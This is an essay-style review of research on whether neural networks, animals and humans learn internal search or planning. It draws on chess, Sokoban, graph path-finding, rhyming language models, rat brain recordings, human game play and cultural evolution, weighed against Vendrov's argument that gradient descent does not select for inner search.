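If search is worth its computation, evolution and gradient descent should sometimes produce systems that search, even when nobody designs them to. Researchers have looked for search inside trained networks and in the behaviour and brains of animals and people. Vendrov judges whether a process is search by how many candidates it evaluates. By that test, a network that only works out what will follow its preferred move isn't searching, even if it falls back on a safe move when that line ends badly. An experiment counts against Vendrov's argument that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search only if it shows that a network considers alternatives and chooses between them by where they lead.

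### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero's policy network can pick a move in a single pass, without tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens during that pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could investigate which squares held important information at each layer.

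The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move, even though the rook doesn't move there until two moves later (counting each side's moves separately).

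The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the position that altered the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's. They then ran the strong network on both versions and copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the network's confidence in the right move fell, that square held information needed for the decision.

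In the layer labelled 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. In each puzzle, 61 squares had no special role, and patching the most influential of them lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

One attention head carries information from the later move back to the earlier one. Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, and each head assigns a weight to every pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues set a single weight in this head to zero, the one linking the third move's square to the first move's, and the log-odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The network has about 1.5 million such weights, and removing the other 4,095 in that head had a much smaller effect. They also trained a simple classifier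 to read the third move's destination from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a classifier trained on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that the network represents and uses future moves. But the researchers used only puzzles with one best line and didn't test whether the network compares lines, so, as they say, it isn't evidence of search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, came closer to testing whether the network compares lines. The study used 609 puzzles with two good continuations, A and B, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disturbing what the network computed about the square of B's third move often made it more likely to play A's first move, and vice versa. So what the network computes about later moves in one line affects whether it chooses the other,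 as would be expected if it compared them. The attention head that carries information from later moves to earlier ones also seemed to work on each line separately.

Cruz found traces of moves as far as the seventh, though the seventh was only weakly readable. The same head seemed to treat a pattern of captures similarly whether it came at moves one to three or three to five. That suggests a reusable procedure, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Comparing two lines also counts as search only to a small degree by Vendrov's test.

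Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, some middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected by the same rules. Nearly half of the "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate. The patching experiments gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working.

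The right move in these puzzles was usually a check or a capture, and 87% involved a sacrifice. In 68% of cases the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken the later layers' bias towards safe positions, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Playing safe is a good rule in most positions, but in these puzzles it led the network to discard a move it had calculated correctly.

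The network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move played. A program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would have corrected nearly all of these mistakes. Training produced a form of look-ahead in this network, but learned heuristics still determined the final move. This is some evidence against Ruthenis's prediction that planning will come to dominate once it appears.

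Leela's network is also an imperfect test of whether search emerges without training that encourages it. The network learned by imitating moves that an earlier version of the program had chosen with tree search, so its training rewarded it for matching the results of a search. A network that learned only from winning and losing would be a better test.

### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on hundreds of thousands of randomly generated levels, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels. They gave it no world model, no search procedure and no examples from a planner. The network has three layers, runs through them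 three times before each move, and keeps its internal state between moves.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. An agent designed to simulate future moves with a learned model solved 84%. All the network's training levels had four boxes, yet its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Earlier researchers had reported a fall of 34% for the other agent.

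Extra thinking time also helped. The network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when it had to wait for up to ten steps before its first move, whereas a fixed table of responses would gain nothing from waiting.

Guez and colleagues also tried a larger version on the hardest levels, where it solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A conventional tree search guided by a small trained network solved 94% but took ten hours, more than 12 times as long. Whether the higher success rate justifies the extra time depends on how much it matters if a level goes unsolved.

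Behaviour alone doesn't show whether such a network plans or has very good heuristics. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of a network of the same design. The probes used the activations at each square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

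To test whether the network uses these routes, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short way or a long way round. Without intervention, the agent took the short way. They then added the probe's pattern for "never step here" to the squares of the short route, along with a pattern favouring the long one. When they made this change in the last layer, the agent took the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% when they used random patterns of the same strength. In similar levels where a box could take a short or a long route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

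The routes also became more accurate as the network received more computation, and this improvement began at about the same point in training as the benefit from waiting. But Bush and colleagues had only examples as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. In one, the network first formed an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the obvious route turned out to be blocked. That looks like evaluation, though a network that gradually repairs a single plan could behave the same way.

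In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They found clear evidence that the network had a plan, since a probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. But they found little evidence of search. They could not locate a stored value for each plan, and the levels where the network gained most from extra computation were not the ones that took a standard search algorithm more work. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

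The same researchers found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with each step. Training apparently taught it to do this to gain time to plan. Its plan grows faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it replaced some of the walking with standing still.

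Six wasted steps subtract 0.6 points, and finishing a level adds 10. Pausing for six steps therefore raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points, or by less if one counts the penalties that accumulate after a level goes wrong. Russell and others proposed this calculation for deciding when to search. Nobody wrote it into the network, and the network need not perform it explicitly. Training only had to strengthen the tendency to pause in positions where pausing had raised the score.

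### Competing routes

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the Sokoban network's procedure in its weights. They found groups of activations that each stand for a direction. A high value in the "right" group at some square means that a box there will be pushed right. The network builds its routes roughly as follows:

1. It marks the squares next to boxes and targets as possible starts and ends of routes.
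2. Learned connections extend each route by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They prefer straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same connections carry these back along the route and erase its last few squares, so that another route can grow instead.
4. Where two routes give different directions for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

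To test the last step, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both were active at first. A slight advantage for one grew until, within about two moves, the other had disappeared. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

Temporarily wiping the stored values of the 59 groups that represent routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 groups cut it by 10.5%. Wiping a random 37 of the route groups still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't only due to how many groups were wiped.

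This changes the 2024 paper's conclusion. The network does hold alternatives at the same time, rejects those that run into obstacles, and selects between the rest. Although the training reward penalises every step, the stored routes contain no record of their length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers were able to exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

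Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both an internal search and an internal objective. The evidence that the Sokoban network searches is fairly convincing. An objective is harder to find, since the network prefers short routes because of how fast routes grow, not because of a score that anyone could read off or replace. This makes it very different from Wentworth's general-purpose search, which takes a goal as its input. The network can handle any arrangement of boxes and targets, but it can only solve Sokoban.

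The network's search is also less general than a textbook search algorithm, which works on a board of any size if it has enough time. The 2024 paper describes how to run the network on bigger boards by replacing its output stage. With that change, it solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted within the original size, but only 64 of 484 in which both sides were longer. On simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded on boards up to 15 squares wide and failed from 16 onwards, however much time it had. Strengthening the route-building connections by a factor of 1.4 later enabled it to solve a board 40 squares wide. So the network had a procedure that could handle longer routes, but training had tuned it to the route lengths it met in practice.

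Sokoban is close to the randomly generated mazes that Vendrov named as an exception, and the network reuses its layers, which he also accepted as favourable to search. Finding search here therefore doesn't refute him, but it does cast doubt on his view that searching requires a network to divide itself between candidates. In the Sokoban network, every square holds a small piece of every route that crosses it, and all the pieces grow in parallel, so an additional route requires hardly any additional computation. This works because pushing a box affects only neighbouring squares. It is less clear how a network would share work between candidates whose effects spread everywhere, such as two business plans.

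### Graphs and rhymes

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points joined by links, and finding a path between two points is one of the simplest search problems. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Perform Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next point on a path to a goal. With a suitable mix of training examples, the networks learned to search. For each point, they computed the set of points reachable from it, and each layer enlarged these sets by combining them. If one layer's sets cover all points within four links, the next layer's can cover all points within eight. The reach can therefore double with each layer, so ten layers could in principle cover paths of about a thousand links.

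This is search over all continuations at once, and no outside program supplied it. It also partly answers the argument in *Searching for Search* that a transformer gains little from search because it must relearn the same function in each layer. Relearning the function is less of a burden when each repetition doubles the range of the search.

But the task became harder for the networks to learn as the graphs grew. Neither adding parameters nor letting the network write out its search step by step solved the problem. So a transformer can represent a search that is hard for gradient descent to find. This matters for Vendrov's argument, which is about what training selects rather than what a network could compute.

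Language models show a looser kind of planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activations represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". The line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word's representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green", although it didn't rhyme.

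The model chose a target word early and wrote towards it. It had at least two candidates, which is more than the original chess experiments showed. The experiments don't show that it compared the candidates by working out what sort of line each would allow. It may have taken the word most strongly associated with the context, as a person might think of "rabbit" after reading about a carrot.

Planning of this kind isn't universal. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed rhymes by improvising one word at a time. The paper also reviews earlier experiments that tried to predict a model's later words from its current activations. The predictions had little success with small models and modest success with larger ones. Even a successful prediction is weak evidence of planning, because the current sentence may make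 the later words easy to guess.

### When planning helps prey

Evolution has had far longer than any training run to produce planners. Whether we should expect it to have done so depends on how often planning beats habit in animals' habitats. *Spatial Planning with Long Visual Range Benefits Escape from Visual Predators in Complex Naturalistic Environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) examined this in simulation. A prey animal had to cross a grid to reach safety while a faster predator hunted it. Obstacles blocked both animals' view and movement, and the environments ranged from open ground to dense cover.

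The planning prey simulated sequences of its own moves and the predator's likely responses, then chose the move with the best predicted result. The researchers varied how many sequences it simulated. The habit-based prey followed routes that had worked before. In separate simulations of open water, the researchers varied how far the animals could see, because light travels much farther through air than through water.

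Planning gave little benefit in water with short visibility, where the prey noticed the predator too late to use a plan. On land, planning had the greatest advantage over habit at intermediate levels of clutter, in landscapes that mixed open patches with clumps of cover, like a savanna. In open or very dense terrain, habit did about as well.

Planning helps only when the prey has a choice that matters and enough information to make it. On open ground, the predator can see the prey wherever it goes, so all routes are about equally dangerous. In dense cover, the prey has few routes to choose from and rarely knows where the predator is. In mixed terrain, one route may pass behind bushes while another crosses the predator's line of sight, and the prey can often see enough to tell which route is hidden.

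The gain from planning is the chance that the prey knows roughly where the predator is, multiplied by how much the best route then improves on the habitual one. The following made-up numbers illustrate this.

| Terrain | Chance of knowing where the predator is | Improvement in survival if it knows | Gain from planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Mixed | 60% | 30 points | 18 points |
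| Dense | 10% | 10 points | 1 point |

Mugan and MacIver suggest that moving from water to land, where vertebrates could see farther, helped make planning worthwhile for them. Their simulation supports this only indirectly, because it shows where an animal that could plan would benefit and takes the animal's model of the world as given. A real animal would have to grow and feed a brain that could plan, and would lose time while planning. In the simulation, moderate clutter made planning more valuable and heavy clutter made it less so, which undermines any simple rule that search becomes less useful as environments become more complicated.

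Recordings from rats' brains suggest that some animals consider alternatives one after another. Rats that reach a junction in a maze sometimes stop and look both ways. *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point* (Johnson and Redish, 2007) reports recordings from hippocampal cells that normally fire when a rat is in a particular place. While the rat stood at the junction, cells for places further along one arm fired in sequence, then cells for places along the other. Rats pause like this less often once they know a maze well and its rewards stay in the same place, as one would expect if habit replaces planning wherever habit is good enough.

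### How brains divide the work

Psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal is acting on habit. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make that food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with nausea, and see whether the rat still presses when no food arrives. After a little training, the rat presses much less, but after a lot of training it presses almost as much as before, even though it no longer wants the food.

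Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explained this in *Uncertainty-Based Competition between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control* by proposing that the brain values actions in two ways. A model-based system works out what an action leads to and how good that outcome is now. A model-free system stores a single number for each action, based on how well it has turned out in the past. Using the stored number takes almost no computation, but the number stays high after the food has lost its appeal, because the rat hasn't yet pressed the lever and found the food unrewarding. These two systems correspond closely to direct and amortised optimisation.

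In their model, the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain. Early in training this is the model-based system, because it makes better use of a few experiences. With more experience the stored values become reliable, while working through a chain of predictions always introduces some error, so control passes to habit. The model also explains why rats with two levers that deliver different foods can keep responding to changes in a food's appeal even after long training. Their task is more complicated, so the stored values take longer to become reliable.

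The lever test is weaker evidence for search than for a world model. To stop pressing, the rat only has to predict the result of one action and find that it doesn't want that result. This is more like the single line of look-ahead in the first chess experiments than a choice among several plans.

Besides being prone to error, computation takes effort. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, had people play two versions of a game in which their first choice led to a second stage with changing rewards. They estimated from the choices how much each person relied on a model of the game. On some rounds, points were worth five times as much. People relied on the model more in these rounds, but only in the version where using it earned more than habit did.

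People seem to consider whether planning will help as well as how much is at stake. If planning earns one extra point on average and the effort feels as unpleasant as losing two, planning isn't worthwhile in an ordinary round, but it is when points count fivefold. This behaviour, like the Sokoban agent's pauses, fits the calculation that Russell and others proposed, though people appear to learn to approximate it from experience rather than work it out explicitly.

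### Whether skill replaces search

If practice turns planning into habit, experts should plan less than beginners. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, using a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Unlike most laboratory tasks, the game is complex enough that players need to look far ahead, but it is simpler than chess, whose complexity makes it hard for researchers to estimate how far ahead a player has looked.

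The researchers fitted a computer model to people's moves. The model scores positions by features such as three pieces in a row with a gap, explores the most promising continuations first, drops poor ones, and sometimes overlooks a feature. It also predicted how long people took to move and where they looked, which makes it more plausible that they were doing something similar. Stronger players' moves fitted a model that looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games played on phones. These players also overlooked fewer features.

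That is evidence against the idea that skill simply replaces search. It is also evidence against the idea that experts succeed by search alone, because better heuristics help them look further ahead. A player who can examine 64 positions can look two moves ahead when considering eight candidates at each step, three moves ahead with four candidates, and six with two. An expert who can discard bad moves at a glance can therefore search more deeply with the same effort.

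The depth is an estimate that depends on the model being roughly right, since nobody can count the positions a person considers. Board games may also favour search more than daily life does, because the opponent keeps producing new positions to work out. Practice probably replaces planning in activities such as tying shoelaces, where the situation hardly changes and the habitual action is already about as good as any alternative.

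### Culture

Even if people plan well, planning may not explain why humans have done so much better than other animals. Vendrov credits language and imitation instead, and adds in the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that individual humans aren't particularly good at thinking, optimising or searching. His opponent replies that search can be important to human abilities whether or not it sets humans apart. Both claims could be true, just as legs are essential to a cheetah's speed but don't explain why it is faster than other cats.

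Decent evidence supports Vendrov's side. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave a long series of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that the early human advantage lies in learning what others know. It is weaker evidence about adults, who can plan in ways that no toddler or chimpanzee can.

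People can also improve a technique without understanding it. In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues asked participants to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving weights along its spokes. Each person had a few attempts and passed their last settings to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the people at the end understood the physics no better than those at the start.

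Somebody still had to try different settings and keep the better ones. Several people compared wheels by testing them on the track, so no individual had to predict which wheel would win. Culture of this kind works much like the selection processes that shape genes and network weights. People try candidates over many lives and pass on a heuristic, and a learner who copies the final settings benefits without repeating any of the attempts.

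This explains techniques that communities can refine over generations better than it explains feats that must succeed with little practice. Before the first Moon landing, NASA's engineers spent more than a year comparing ways to get there. They considered landing an entire large rocket and assembling a spacecraft in Earth orbit, and in 1962 they chose to send a small lander down from lunar orbit. They had inherited their physics and most of their engineering but had no earlier landing to copy.
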